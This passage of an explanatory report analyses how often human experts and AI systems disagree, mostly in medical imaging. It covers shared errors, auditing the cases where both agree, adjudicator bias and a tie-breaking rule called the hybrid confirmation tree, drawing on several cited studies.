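| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 30.8% | 38.4% | 52.9% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 37.6% | 34.0% | 20.9% |

Humans mostly agreed with each other about whether an X-ray was normal, as did AIs, but humans and AIs disagreed much more often. This suggests that the two groups apply different standards or make different systematic errors. For atelectasis, the AIs disagreed with each other more than they did with humans, so an AI-human disagreement may depend more on which AI the hospital uses than on the patient. The AIs agreed with each other more on pneumothorax, but they weren't necessarily right, since models that learned from similar data can make the same mistakes.

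These comparisons are rough. The human-human rates come from 300 images, while the rates involving AI come from 604 images in two other collections, so differences between the images may explain some of the gaps. Readers could also open the original radiology report after about two minutes, which may have brought their answers closer together. On the larger set of images with several readings, the study reports near-perfect agreement on pneumothorax (kappa 0.92), which is hard to reconcile with a disagreement rate of 37.6%. The table is more useful for suggesting where to look for causes than for estimating how often radiologists disagree at work.

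Sharma and colleagues also trained a model to predict disagreement from the image alone, which could in principle identify hard cases before anyone reads them. Its average prediction for human-human disagreement was 36.0%, close to the actual 31.8%. But it predicted the most disagreement, 39.2%, for normal X-rays, where the readers disagreed least, so an accurate average is not enough for choosing which patients need another look. The model's predictions of AI-human disagreement followed the differences between findings much better.

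### Finding out why they disagreed

A disagreement between a human and an AI can come from ambiguous evidence, a human lapse, a weakness in the AI, information that only one of them has, or different cut-offs. Each cause needs a different remedy, and a hospital can test for each by changing one thing at a time and having the case read again.

Additional readers can help distinguish a lapse from ambiguous evidence, provided none of them sees an earlier answer. With the error rates in the worked example, five readers would all give the same answer on 90% of easy cases but only 8% of hard ones. If all five contradict the original reader, that reader probably slipped. The hospital can check by giving that reader the scan again some weeks later, mixed in with other scans. If the five disagree with each other, the evidence is probably ambiguous, and a further test may be more useful than another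 opinion.

Readers sometimes disagree because the question is ambiguous, even when the image is clear. In the *CheXthought* data, readers agreed well on fractures (kappa 0.70), which are rare but look distinctive. They agreed much less on "Pleural Other" (kappa 0.23), a category that combines thickening, scarring and other changes to the lining of the lungs. Sharma and colleagues conclude that unclear definitions caused more disagreement than rarity did. A hospital can test for this by writing a stricter definition and having the readers label the same images again. If most of the disagreement disappears, the hospital needs a better form rather than a more experienced reviewer.

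An AI weakness usually appears as a pattern across many cases. A hospital can group human-AI disagreements by finding, scanner and type of patient, then check each group against a reference standard. In the neck-fracture study, six of the AI's 14 false alarms came from wear and other degenerative changes in the spine, and three from old fractures. Another test is to cover the part of the image that shows the disease and run the AI again. If the AI still reports the disease, it can't have based that answer on the covered part. When Sharma and colleagues did this, MedGemma 1.5 still reported the disease in 47% of cases overall and in 75% of pneumothorax cases.

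To test whether extra information caused the disagreement, the hospital can give the radiologist and the AI the same records and have both read the scan again. The radiologist may know why a doctor ordered the scan or have last year's images for comparison, while the AI has only today's scan. In *CheXthought*, readings that mentioned the patient's history matched the original report 4.5 percentage points more often than readings that didn't. When Sharma and colleagues compared readings of the same image, the difference shrank to 1.4 points. The history helped on 29% of images and hurt on 27%. Most of the apparent benefit came from differences between the images, so the test has to use the same case twice.

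Different cut-offs can produce disagreements even when a radiologist and an AI rank scans in the same order of suspicion. If one recalls the top 50 of 1,000 scans and the other recalls the top 100, they will disagree on the 50 scans ranked 51st to 100th, always in the same direction. If the hospital has stored the AI's scores, it can move the AI's cut-off and count how many disagreements disappear. Those that remain reflect a real difference in how the two judge the scans. A language model that answers only yes or no has no visible score, so the hospital would first have to ask it for a graded answer.

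These causes often occur together. A faint shadow on a poor image may be ambiguous and also fall between two cut-offs, so the tests are more useful for explaining a service's disagreements as a group than for identifying the cause of each one.

### AI systems that learn from human labels

Many medical AIs learn from images that doctors have labelled. If doctors regularly overlook a certain kind of fracture, the training images will include many examples of it labelled as normal, and the AI may learn to overlook it too. A radiologist and the AI can then make the same error even though they work separately. Sharma and colleagues warn that labels from small groups of readers, often at a single hospital, can pass such biases on to models, which may amplify them.

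Taking the majority of several labels removes most individual lapses but not mistakes that most readers make. If each of five readers has a 2% chance of mislabelling a scan, their majority is almost never wrong. If each has a 42% chance, the majority is wrong 35% of the time, and at 60% it is wrong 68% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in programs that vote. An AI trained on such labels would make fewer errors on most cases but more on those that already mislead most radiologists, and disagreement cannot expose those shared errors.

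A test with the same kind of labels won't detect the problem. If doctors made the same mistake when labelling the test images, the AI gets credit for repeating it. *CheXthought* acknowledges a similar limitation in its original reports, since each gives one radiologist's interpretation and may be wrong. Labels based on biopsies, later scans or the course of the illness can reveal these shared mistakes, because they don't depend on what a doctor saw in the original image.

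### Auditing the cases where both agree

No rule based on disagreement can find shared errors. To find them, a hospital has to check a random sample of agreements against a reference standard. Many studies omit this step. Sung and colleagues mention two earlier studies that compared neck-fracture AI with the radiologists' reports and had another radiologist review only the discordant cases. Those studies counted every agreement as correct, so they could not find shared errors.

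In the worked example, 871 of 1,000 cases are agreements, and 4.1% of these are wrong. An audit of 200 random agreements would find about eight shared errors. Scaled to all 871 agreements, that gives about 35 shared errors per 1,000 cases, close to the true 35.6. The estimate is uncertain, since eight errors in 200 are compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 8%. The hospital can estimate the human's overall error rate by adding the shared errors to the human-only errors found by checking the disagreements, and can estimate the AI's in the same way.

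Another reader of the same kind makes a poor reference standard for an audit. A third judge with the same error rates who checked all 871 agreements would catch only 58% of the shared errors, because nearly all of them are on hard cases. The judge would also wrongly dispute about 44 correct agreements, twice the number of errors caught. The audit would put the error rate at 7.4%, when it is actually 4.1%. A biopsy or a later outcome is a better standard where one is available. Otherwise, a panel of specialists with more information than the original readers had is better than one more opinion on the same image.

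Showing that shared errors are very rare takes a large sample. According to *Modelling software design diversity*, a program must handle about 4,600 inputs without a failure before one can be 99% confident that it fails on no more than 1 in 1,000. By the same arithmetic, a hospital must check about 4,600 human-AI agreements and find no errors to be 99% confident that no more than 1 in 1,000 is wrong.

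Screening makes this harder because most agreements concern healthy people. In the earlier example of 10,000 mammograms, about 1 in 2,200 women cleared by both the radiologist and the AI had cancer, so a random audit of 1,000 of them would probably find none. The service can instead sample some groups more heavily, for example by checking one in ten of the scans that the AI scored just below its cut-off and one in a hundred of the rest. Each cancer found in the first group then counts as ten and each in the second as a hundred. The audit must include some scans with very low scores, because checking only borderline scans would miss any cancer that the AI scored very low and the radiologist also missed.

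## Measured error rates in agreeing and disagreeing cases

Researchers can compare error rates in agreeing and disagreeing cases only if both kinds of case have a reference standard and the human and the AI answer separately. Berger and colleagues analysed ten sets of yes/no decisions that meet these conditions. The sets contain more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases, ranging from skin lesions to fake hotel reviews.

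### Ten datasets with separate answers

Berger and colleagues compared the AI's answer to each case with the answers of people who had not seen the AI's answer. On average, the human and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. In 21% of all cases they disagreed and the AI was right, and in 13% they disagreed and the human was right. The AI was right in 77% of cases overall.

The other error rates follow from these figures. The AI was wrong in 23% of all cases, and 13% were disagreements. The other 10% must have been agreements, in which the human gave the same wrong answer. For 1,000 cases, that gives:

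| | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both right | 560 |
| Only the human wrong | 210 |
| Only the AI wrong | 130 |
| Both wrong | 100 |

When the human and the AI disagreed, the human was wrong 62% of the time and the AI 38%. When they agreed, both were wrong about 15% of the time, though the published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be from 14% to 17%. The human's overall error rate was about 31%, so the human was twice as likely as usual to be wrong when disagreeing with the AI. Disagreements made up 34% of cases but contained 68% of the human's errors.

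When these people and AIs agreed, they were wrong 15% of the time. That is far higher than in the earlier worked examples, mainly because these people and AIs were less accurate. Even if their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong in about 7% of cases. Both were actually wrong in 10%, which suggests their errors were somewhat related, although that figure combines ten very different tasks.

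The disagreement rate also varied widely between the tasks:

| Task | Disagreement rate | AI accuracy | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel lesions on video, expert doctors | 20% | 79% | Tissue examination |
| Book reviews, positive or negative | 22% | 84% | Sentiment label |
| Bowel lesions on video, less experienced doctors | 25% | 79% | Tissue examination |
| Beer reviews, positive or negative | 30% | 84% | Sentiment label |
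| Skin cancer, 196 lesions | 33% | 80% | Biopsy |
| Skin cancer, 24 lesions | 35% | 83% | Label in an image archive |
| Rearrest within three years | 38% | 67% | Later arrests |
| Deepfake videos | 42% | 78% | How the video was made |
| News headlines, true or false | 48% | 52% | Headlines of known accuracy |
| Hotel reviews, genuine or fake | 49% | 87% | Who wrote the review |

The most accurate AI disagreed with people most often. It judged hotel reviews, a task on which people were right only 51% of the time. Anyone who guesses at random on a yes/no question will disagree with any AI about half the time, however accurate the AI is.

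Berger and colleagues also give human accuracy for the book reviews (88%), so the formulas from the earlier section can be used to calculate the AI's error rate in agreements and disagreements for both tasks. For book reviews, the AI was wrong in about 59% of disagreements but only 4% of agreements. For hotel reviews, it was wrong in about 13% of both, so a disagreement was almost no help in identifying the AI's mistakes, though the human was wrong in 87% of disagreements. A person's disagreement with an AI helps find its errors only if the person is better than chance at the task.

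Counting uncertain answers as wrong affected some of the rates. ChatGPT 3.5 was unsure about 65% of the true headlines it judged, so a reader who correctly believed one of those headlines counted as disagreeing with the AI, even though the AI had not called it false. In the bowel-lesion data, uncertain answers from doctors and the AI also count as wrong, so a lesion that left both unsure counts as a shared error.

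Several of the tasks also used artificial mixtures of cases. Half the videos were deepfakes, half the headlines were false, and the larger skin-cancer set came from a test collection of 100 melanomas and 100 harmless moles. Disagreement rates would probably be lower in a clinic where most patients are healthy.

### X-rays in a French emergency department

In *Assessment of a combined musculoskeletal and chest deep learning-based detection solution*, Parpaleix, Parsy and colleagues (2023) studied 1,772 patients who had X-rays at the emergency department of Valenciennes General Hospital in 2020. An emergency physician read each X-ray first, and a radiologist reported on it within a day, both without AI. The researchers later ran the images through Milvue's commercial software, which looks for fractures, collapsed lungs and five other findings.

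The emergency physicians were wrong in 172 cases and the AI in 211, and both were wrong in 17. They disagreed on 349 cases, or 20% of the total. The physicians were wrong in 155 of these (44%) and the AI in 194 (56%). They agreed on the other 1,423 cases and were wrong in 1.2% of them.

These results closely match the earlier example of two judges who are each 90% accurate and make unrelated errors. If the errors here had been unrelated, about 20 would have been shared, slightly more than the 17 that Parpaleix and colleagues counted. The physicians made 90% of their errors in cases where they disagreed with the AI.

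The published error counts also show what happened in each direction:

| | Cases | Cases with a real finding |
|---|---|---|
| Both flagged something | 550 | 540 |
| Only the physician flagged something | 160 | 37 |
| Only the AI flagged something | 189 | 32 |
| Neither flagged anything | 873 | 7 |

When only the AI or only the physician flagged an X-ray, the flag was usually wrong. The AI was correct in 17% of the cases it alone flagged, and physicians in 23% of theirs. The AI's solo flags still included 32 of the 39 cases (82%) that physicians had wrongly cleared, a somewhat lower capture rate than for errors overall.

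The first author co-founded and chairs Milvue, so an independent replication would be useful. The reference standard also has the same gap as the neck-fracture study's, because nobody rechecked the cases on which the emergency physician and the first radiologist agreed. A senior radiologist settled only those on which they differed.

### Rectal cancer scans checked against surgery

Surgery provides a stronger reference standard. In *A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), all 46 test patients had surgery within 30 days of their CT scan, with no other treatment in between, so a pathologist could establish how far each tumour had grown. The radiologist and the AI had to decide whether each tumour was within the bowel wall (stage T1 or T2) or had grown through it (T3), which affects whether a patient needs treatment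 before surgery.

Tsai and colleagues report that the radiologist and the AI agreed on 35 patients and that 33 of these agreements were correct, but their other results imply 32. They report 38 correct answers for the radiologist and 37 for the AI, or 75 in total. Because there were only two possible answers, exactly one was correct in each of the 11 disagreements. That leaves 64 correct answers among the agreements, or 32 patients whom both staged correctly. The error rate among agreements would then be 3 in 35, or about 9%, instead of the 6% implied by the published figure.

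By the same arithmetic, the radiologist was right in six of the 11 disagreements and the AI in five. A disagreement was therefore a good reason to doubt both answers but gave almost no indication of which was right. This fits Tsai and colleagues' suggestion of further review or an MRI scan when the two disagree. With only 35 agreements, the true error rate among them could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%.

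The radiologist and the AI also made different kinds of mistakes. The radiologist overstaged seven patients, perhaps out of caution, and understaged one, while the AI overstaged four and understaged five. A hospital with more data could use this difference to interpret disagreements according to whether the radiologist or the AI gave the higher stage. In this sample, the radiologist missed only one of the 19 T3 tumours, so a radiologist's T1 or T2 was more trustworthy than the AI's.

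### Disputes that one side usually wins

Three other studies report much more lopsided results. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025), the radiologists were right in most of the cases where they and the software disagreed. The study tested a later version of Milvue's software on X-rays of 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta (brittle bone disease). Repeated fractures make these children's bones look unusual, and the software had not been trained specifically on such patients.

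Seven radiologists read the images without AI, and two other consultants agreed on the correct answers, using earlier images and clinical information that the seven did not have. Pauling and colleagues examined the 86 disputes in which at least five of the seven radiologists contradicted the AI. The radiologists were right in 76 of them (88%). The AI had missed a fracture in 52 of those 76 and raised a false alarm in the other 24.

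Much of the radiologists' advantage comes from counting only disagreements where the radiologists had a clear majority view. A single radiologist was right on 83% of examinations on average, compared with 75% for the AI. If their errors were unrelated, one radiologist would be right in only about 63% of disagreements with the AI. A hospital where one person reads each X-ray shouldn't expect that person to be right in 88% of disagreements.

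In the second part of the experiment, the radiologists read the images again at least eight weeks later, this time with the AI's output. When they changed an answer to match the AI's, the change was correct 83% of the time. The AI was therefore right in many of its disagreements with individual radiologists, even though it was usually wrong when it disagreed with a majority of them.

The AI's accuracy also depends on the patients. Among the 478 children in the French emergency study, Milvue's software detected 94% of the cases with a finding and correctly cleared 85% of the others. In the children with brittle bones, it detected 86% of the examinations with a fracture and correctly cleared only 57% of the rest. A hospital that used its ordinary patients to estimate how often the AI was right in disagreements would have trusted it too much with these children.

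In *A Confidence–Diversity Framework for Calibrating AI Judgement in Accessible Qualitative Coding Tasks*, Zhao and Liu (2025) used a panel of eight language-model variants to label 71 interview excerpts with ten themes. Three experts then reviewed 266 instances in which the models disagreed with the original human labels, and sided with the panel's majority in 233 of them (87.6%).

Choosing disagreements doesn't make the test harder for the AI than for the human, because every disagreement is a possible error by either one. Zhao and Liu nevertheless describe the test as conservative because it concentrates on possible AI errors. The paper gives the audit's share as 4.7%, which matches 266 of the 5,680 individual model decisions. If the researchers counted the instances this way, several may concern the same excerpt and theme, and the sample contains less independent evidence than it appears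 to. The excerpts came from only four people, and the task was fairly easy for language models.

### Lung nodules and a strict matching rule

The most one-sided result comes from *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026), which compared an AI tool's output with radiologists' reports on 650 consecutive chest scans at Massachusetts General Hospital. The tool, which the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared for clinical use, looks for small lung growths called nodules. Its output differed from the radiologist's report in 546 scans (84%). A senior radiologist reviewed these scans and upheld the original report in all but two.

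The matching rule explains some of the disagreement. For a scan to count as an agreement, the AI and the report had to match on the number, size, location and type of the nodules, including those too small to affect treatment. In 206 of the 546 disagreeing scans, the discrepancies concerned only such minor details. The other 340 involved nodules that Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues call actionable, meaning they could change what a doctor does next. In 180 of these 340, or 28% of all scans, the AI and the report mainly disagreed about whether a nodule was present.

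Even the more serious category may be too broad. Actionable nodules are generally defined as at least 6 mm in diameter, but two of the examples of missed actionable nodules measured 4 mm and 2 mm. A hospital that wanted to escalate disagreements would need a much narrower rule, since reviewing 84% of scans would be almost the same as reading every scan twice.

The radiologists had access to the AI's output when they wrote their reports. If they corrected some of their mistakes after seeing it, those cases became agreements and were no longer part of the comparison. The remaining disagreements would then be mainly cases where a radiologist had considered the AI's answer and rejected it, or had ignored the AI. The AI would probably have been right in more of the disagreements if the radiologists had written their reports before seeing its output.

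### Diagnoses of hospital patients in Japan

Open-ended diagnosis is harder to score than a yes/no question. Kawamura, Harada and colleagues (2022), in *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients*, studied an AI system at a Japanese hospital. The system asks patients around 20 questions on a tablet and gives the doctor a list of ten possible illnesses. The researchers reviewed the records of 146 outpatients who needed unplanned admission within 14 days. At least two reviewers assessed whether the doctor had made a diagnostic error at the first visit, and they found 16 errors (11%).

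The final diagnosis was confirmed for 138 patients and appeared on the AI's list for half of them. Doctors made errors in 11 of the 69 cases (16%) in which the list lacked the final diagnosis and in 5 of the 69 (7%) in which the list included it. This difference could easily be due to chance (*P* = 0.18).

It also compares cases the AI got wrong with cases it got right, rather than disagreements with agreements. A doctor can't use this distinction as a trigger, because nobody knows at the first visit whether the list contains the final diagnosis. The doctor can only check whether their own diagnosis is on the list.

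Kawamura and colleagues describe each error in enough detail to estimate roughly how well that check would work. In four of the 16 errors, the doctor's wrong diagnosis was on the AI's list, so the check would not have flagged it. In ten, it was not on the list, and in the other two the doctor had no initial diagnosis. Assuming that doctors who made no error had named the final diagnosis at the first visit, their diagnosis was on the list in 64 cases and missing from it in 58. The error rate would then be 4 in 68 (6%) when the doctor's diagnosis was on the list and 10 in 68 (15%) when it was not.

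Reviewing every patient flagged by this check would have caught most of the errors, but it would have meant reviewing half the patients, and the sample is too small to show that this works better than choosing patients at random. The doctors could also see the list, so some may have taken their diagnosis from it. Age was a clearer warning sign, as doctors made errors with 15 of the 96 patients aged 65 or older (16%) but only one of the 50 younger patients (2%).

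### Language models and ward doctors in South Africa

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) compared diagnoses from ten language models with those that doctors had recorded on the wards of a large public hospital in Johannesburg. The models, all available in October 2025, received notes, laboratory results, scans and radiology reports from real admissions. Pairs of specialists then established reference diagnoses for 300 patients.

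The researchers chose 139 of these patients roughly at random and the other 161 because the models and the ward doctors disagreed most about them. To find the second group, they temporarily treated the ward diagnosis as correct and scored how safe the models' answers would be for the patient. A low average score meant that most models differed from the ward diagnosis in a way that could affect treatment.

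All ten models scored higher on average than the ward doctors for diagnosis and treatment safety in both groups of patients, so the models' advantage didn't come only from selecting disputed cases. But these average quality scores don't show how often each side was right when the two disagreed. A jury of three AI models, made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, produced the scores after being calibrated against human specialists. Those companies also made most of the models under test, so the jury may have shared some of those models' blind spots.

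The specialists sometimes disagreed strongly with the models. The two most senior panels reviewed 20 of the most extreme disagreements, and Bassett and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that the models' combined diagnoses were better than those of the first panels. This is a reason for caution about treating expert opinion as the correct answer, but 20 extreme cases can't show how often the specialists were wrong in general.

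### The effect of checking only disagreements

The table below compares the six sets of results that report who was right in disputes over the same task.

| Task | Human right when they disagreed | Both wrong when they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten datasets, average | 38% | 15% |
| Emergency X-rays | 56% | 1.2% |
| Rectal cancer staging | 55% | 9% |
| Fractures in brittle bones | 88% (majority disputes only) | Not reported |
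| Themes in interviews | 12% | Not reported |
| Lung nodules | 99.6% | Not checked |

In the lung-nodule study, an expert reviewed only the disagreements, and the figure for interview themes also comes only from disagreements. Zhao and Liu had researchers check a random sample of all the coding decisions, but they don't report how often the models and the original coders were both wrong. Checking only disagreements saves work, but it misses every error the human and the AI share, which makes both look more accurate than they are.

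Checking only the disagreements makes error rates look lower than they are. On average across the ten datasets, the human and the AI disagree in 340 of every 1,000 cases. A researcher who checks only those cases and assumes the 660 agreements are correct will find 210 human errors and 130 AI errors, and will report error rates of 21% and 13%. The true rates are 31% and 23%, because both parties were also wrong in 100 of the agreements. The capture rate will appear to be 100%, because the researcher hasn't looked for errors among the agreements.

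The difference between the two error rates is still correct, at 8 percentage points. Checking disagreements can therefore show which party is more accurate if the reviewer is reliable, but it exaggerates that party's relative advantage. In this example, the AI appears to make 38% fewer errors than the human, when it really makes 26% fewer.

The bias also hides mistakes that an AI has learned from human labels. When the AI repeats a radiologist's error, the two agree, so the study records neither error.

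The emergency X-ray study has a different version of the problem, because its senior radiologist reviewed only disagreements between the emergency physician and the first radiologist. About 1,580 X-rays never reached the senior radiologist. Suppose the physician and first radiologist were both wrong on 1% of these, or 16 cases, and the AI was right on eight of them. The study would have counted the AI's eight correct answers as errors, and the eight errors it shared with the physician as correct. The error rate among human-AI agreements would then be 1.8% instead of 1.2%. The senior radiologist changed the first radiologist's diagnosis in 18 of about 190 disputed cases, so the original reports did contain some mistakes.

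### Adjudicators who can see both answers

If the adjudicator, who decides which answer was right, knows which answer came from a colleague and which from a machine, their general opinion of either one can influence the verdict. In the lung-nodule study, the adjudicator had both the original report and the AI's output. He co-authored the study and worked in the hospital's thoracic imaging division. His verdicts may all have been correct, but the study has no biopsies or follow-up scans to test them against.

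An adjudicator's modest preference for one side can change the result considerably. Suppose the AI is right in 62% of disputes, as in the ten datasets. An adjudicator who sides with the human by default in one dispute out of five, and judges the rest perfectly, will find the human right in about 50% of all disputes instead of 38%. With the same preference for the AI, the adjudicator will find the AI right in about 70%. Zhao and Liu don't say whether their three experts knew which labels came from the AI, so such a preference could have affected their result in either direction.

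Hiding the source of each answer removes some of this bias, but the adjudicator may still lean towards one of the two answers when both are wrong. It is safer to have the adjudicator judge the case before seeing either. In the first panels of the South African study, for example, two specialists reviewed each patient separately and agreed on a diagnosis before seeing the ward's answer and then a model's. The senior panels, by contrast, saw both earlier diagnoses when they settled the 20 most disputed cases.

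Adjudicators who know that every case is a dispute may also look harder for a mistake. Mixing in some unmarked agreements prevents this and also helps measure shared errors. At the rates in the ten datasets, adding 100 random agreements to 340 disagreements would increase the adjudicator's work by less than a third and include about 15 errors that would otherwise go unchecked.

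## Asking a second person to break the tie

When a radiologist and an AI disagree about a patient, one simple rule is to ask a second person to break the tie. Berger and colleagues call this the hybrid confirmation tree, and in two papers from 2026 they tested it on existing data from medicine, forecasting and other fields.

### How the hybrid confirmation tree works

A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that person's answer is final. On a yes/no question, the second person always sides with either the first person or the AI, and every final answer has the support of at least one person.

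In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger and colleagues calculate the rule's accuracy from *p*, the accuracy of each person, and *q*, the accuracy of the AI. If all their errors are unrelated, the final answer can be correct in three ways:

- The first person and the AI are both right, with probability *pq*.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right, with probability *p*(1 − *q*)*p*.
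- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right, with probability (1 − *p*)*qp*.

The accuracy is the sum of these probabilities:

Accuracy = *pq* + *p*²(1 − *q*) + *pq*(1 − *p*)

The cost is the average number of human judgments per case, which is 1 plus the disagreement rate:

Cost = 1 + *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

If the AI and both people are 90% accurate, the tree is right 97.2% of the time and needs 1.18 human judgments per case. A majority vote of three such people, with the third voting only if the first two disagree, is just as accurate but needs 2.18 judgments. Because the tree gives one of the three votes to the AI, it is more accurate than the human majority when the AI is more accurate than a person, and less accurate when the AI is less accurate, provided their errors are unrelated.

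Beating the AI alone is harder. The tree's answer differs from the AI's only when both people contradict the AI, so the tree does better only if the people are usually right in those cases. If each person is 70% accurate and all errors are unrelated, this holds as long as the AI's accuracy is below about 84%. If each person is 90% accurate, the limit rises to almost 99%.

These limits fall quickly when people share errors. Suppose a second human who is 85% accurate joins the earlier pair of an 85% accurate human and a 95% accurate AI. If all three make unrelated errors, the tree is right 96.5% of the time, slightly more often than the AI. If the second human instead copied the first on 13% of cases and judged the rest separately, the tree would be no better than the AI.

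Shared human errors lower the accuracy of a human majority even more than the tree's. Suppose the AI and each person are 90% accurate, each additional person independently copies the first on 40% of cases, and the AI's errors remain unrelated to theirs. The copying reduces the tree's accuracy from 97.2% to 94.3%, and the human majority's from 97.2% to 92.6%.

### Six datasets compared with a human majority

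Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six sets of human and AI answers to questions with known outcomes. For each case, they formed every possible pair of people and put the AI's answer between them. They compared the results with majority votes by groups of three drawn from the same people.

| Task | Cases | Gain over a three-person majority |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, images taken with a dermoscope | 100 | 10.4 points |
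| Skin cancer, ordinary photographs | 100 | 8.5 points |
| Deepfake videos | 54 | 7.9 points |
| Rearrest within two years | 1,000 | 2.3 points |
| World events, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 10.4 points |
| World events, ForecastBench | 422 | 4.5 points |

The tree also needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, and it beat majorities of up to 15 people on all six tasks. In five of the six, people's answers overlapped more with each other's than with the AI's, so replacing one of three people with the AI added a more independent vote. Berger and colleagues chose the AI cut-off that made the tree most accurate on each task, which could have made it look more accurate than it is, but the results were similar when they chose the cut-off on some cases and tested it on others.

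The AI alone was more accurate than the tree on all six tasks, even predicting rearrest, where the AI was a simple formula that used only a person's age and number of previous crimes and was only slightly more accurate than people. A hospital with an AI this good relative to its staff would make fewer errors by using the AI's answer every time. It would have reason to use the tree only if it wanted a person to approve each decision, or if its tie-breakers were better than the average person in these datasets.

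A service can also choose which errors to avoid by moving the AI's cut-off. If the AI flags nothing, a case counts as positive only when both people flag it, which keeps false alarms low. If the AI flags everything, one person's flag is enough, and the tree finds more disease. For each of the six tasks, at least one cut-off between these extremes gave more true positives and fewer false alarms than the human majority.

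### Compared with showing people the AI's advice

Many services show the AI's answer to the person making the decision, who can accept or reject it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues compared this approach with the tree on the ten datasets described earlier. The tree was 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average (plausible range 3.7 to 5.3). The gain was smallest for beer reviews, at about a quarter of a point, and largest for hotel reviews, at 6.6 points. The tree correctly identified more of the positive cases in all ten datasets, but more of the negative cases in only five.

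The tree uses more human work in this comparison. It needed a tie-breaker in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, while a person with AI advice decides alone. If the disagreement rate is about a third, the tree would need roughly 340 extra judgments per 1,000 cases and would avoid about 45 errors, or one for every seven or eight extra judgments.

Explaining the AI's answers usually did not make people as accurate as the tree. Four of the datasets included experiments in which people also saw explanations, such as highlighted words or similar examples. Across 16 versions of these experiments, the tree was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and less accurate in three. All three exceptions involved hotel reviews, which people judged barely better than chance. When people saw the AI's answer and a statement of its accuracy, they beat the tree by six points, because a tie-breaker who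 is guessing overturns many of the AI's correct answers.

Berger and colleagues distinguish two reasons why people use advice badly. People can reject too much of it, or they can fail to tell good advice from bad. For hotel reviews, people could have matched the tree just by accepting more advice, since the AI was right 87% of the time. For book reviews, where people and the AI were both accurate, they would have needed to get much better at recognising the AI's mistakes.

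### How often the tie-breaker is right

When the first person agrees with the AI, the tree gives the same answer as the AI alone. The tree can therefore be more accurate than the AI only if the tie-breaker is right in more of the disagreements than the AI is.

In the ten datasets, the AI was right and the first person wrong in 21% of cases, and the reverse was true in 13%. The tie-breaker sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, and rejected its answer in 47% of those where it was wrong. For every 100 cases, the tie-breaker was therefore right in about 15 of the 21 disagreements where the AI was right and six of the 13 where it was wrong. That is 21 of 34 disagreements, or 62%, the same share that the AI got right.

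People who saw the AI's advice accepted it in only 34% of disagreements where it was right and rejected it in 80% of those where it was wrong. The same arithmetic gives the accuracy of four rules for settling a disagreement:

| Who decides when they disagree | Right in disagreements | Right overall |
|---|---|---|
| The first person, ignoring the AI | 38% | 69% |
| The first person, after seeing the AI's advice | 52% | 74% |
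| A second person | 62% | 77% |
| The AI | 62% | 77% |

These figures are approximate because they combine rounded averages from ten tasks. For example, the tree's advantage over advice comes out at about 3.5 points instead of the published 4.45. Still, an average tie-breaker appears to add nothing to the AI's accuracy across these tasks, although the result varies by task.

Other results in the same paper give nearly the same total but a different split. The tree was right 15.9 percentage points more often than one person working alone when the AI was right, and 17.2 points less often when the AI was wrong. Combined with the disagreement rates, these differences imply that the tie-breaker was right in about 58% of disagreements where the AI was right and 70% of those where the first person was right, or 63% overall.

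The published 71% and 47% may give every case equal weight, regardless of how many people disagreed with the AI about it. If so, 58% and 70% better describe a typical disagreement. By those figures, a tie-breaker seems to lean towards the first person, as one would expect if people find the same cases hard.

### Choosing a tie-breaker by skill

A more accurate tie-breaker improves the results considerably. For five of the tasks, Berger and colleagues divided people into three equal groups according to their accuracy without AI. They then compared the tree with giving the first person AI advice. The table shows the difference in percentage points:

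| First person | Weak tie-breaker | Average tie-breaker | Strong tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
| Average | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
| Strong | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

When the tie-breaker was weak, the first person would have done slightly better with AI advice instead. A strong tie-breaker helped everybody, especially the weakest first readers. Berger and colleagues therefore recommend using less experienced staff for the first judgment and senior staff as tie-breakers, since senior staff would see only the disputed minority of cases.

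However, the groups are based on measured accuracy, and senior doctors aren't necessarily more accurate. Berger and colleagues also ranked people using the same answers they then used to break ties, so some of the strong tie-breakers may have been lucky. On the deepfake task, each person judged only about ten videos. Someone who is normally right 75% of the time has a 24% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right and a 22% chance of getting six or fewer. A hospital has to choose its tie-breakers before it sees their answers, so it should expect smaller gains than the table shows.

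It would be better to choose tie-breakers by their record on past disagreements with a known outcome. In the ten datasets, a tie-breaker who was right in 80% of disagreements would raise the tree's overall accuracy from 77% to about 83%. Someone with an excellent record on ordinary cases could be right in fewer than 80% of disagreements if they tend to make the same mistakes as their colleagues.

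Both papers reanalyse old answers, so the people whose answers broke the ties didn't know they were tie-breakers, and they saw neither of the earlier answers. In a working service, the tie-breaker would know that every case was a dispute, which could affect the verdict, as it can an adjudicator's. The AIs are also dated. ChatGPT 3.5 judged the news headlines, and a June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the ForecastBench predictions. A stronger AI would be right in more of its disagreements with people, so a tie-breaker would have to be more accurate to add anything.

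### Essay scoring

Examination boards have used a similar rule for more than two decades. According to the study site Syvum, from 1999 a person and a program called e-rater each scored essays for the GMAT, a business-school entrance test, on a six-point scale. If their scores differed by at most one point, the result stood. Otherwise a second person read the essay and settled the score.

The GRE, a test for graduate-school applicants, used the e-rater program only to check human essay scores. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe the method in a chapter for the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the test. If e-rater's score was close enough to the human score, the human score stood. If not, a second person scored the essay, and the final score was the average of the two human scores.

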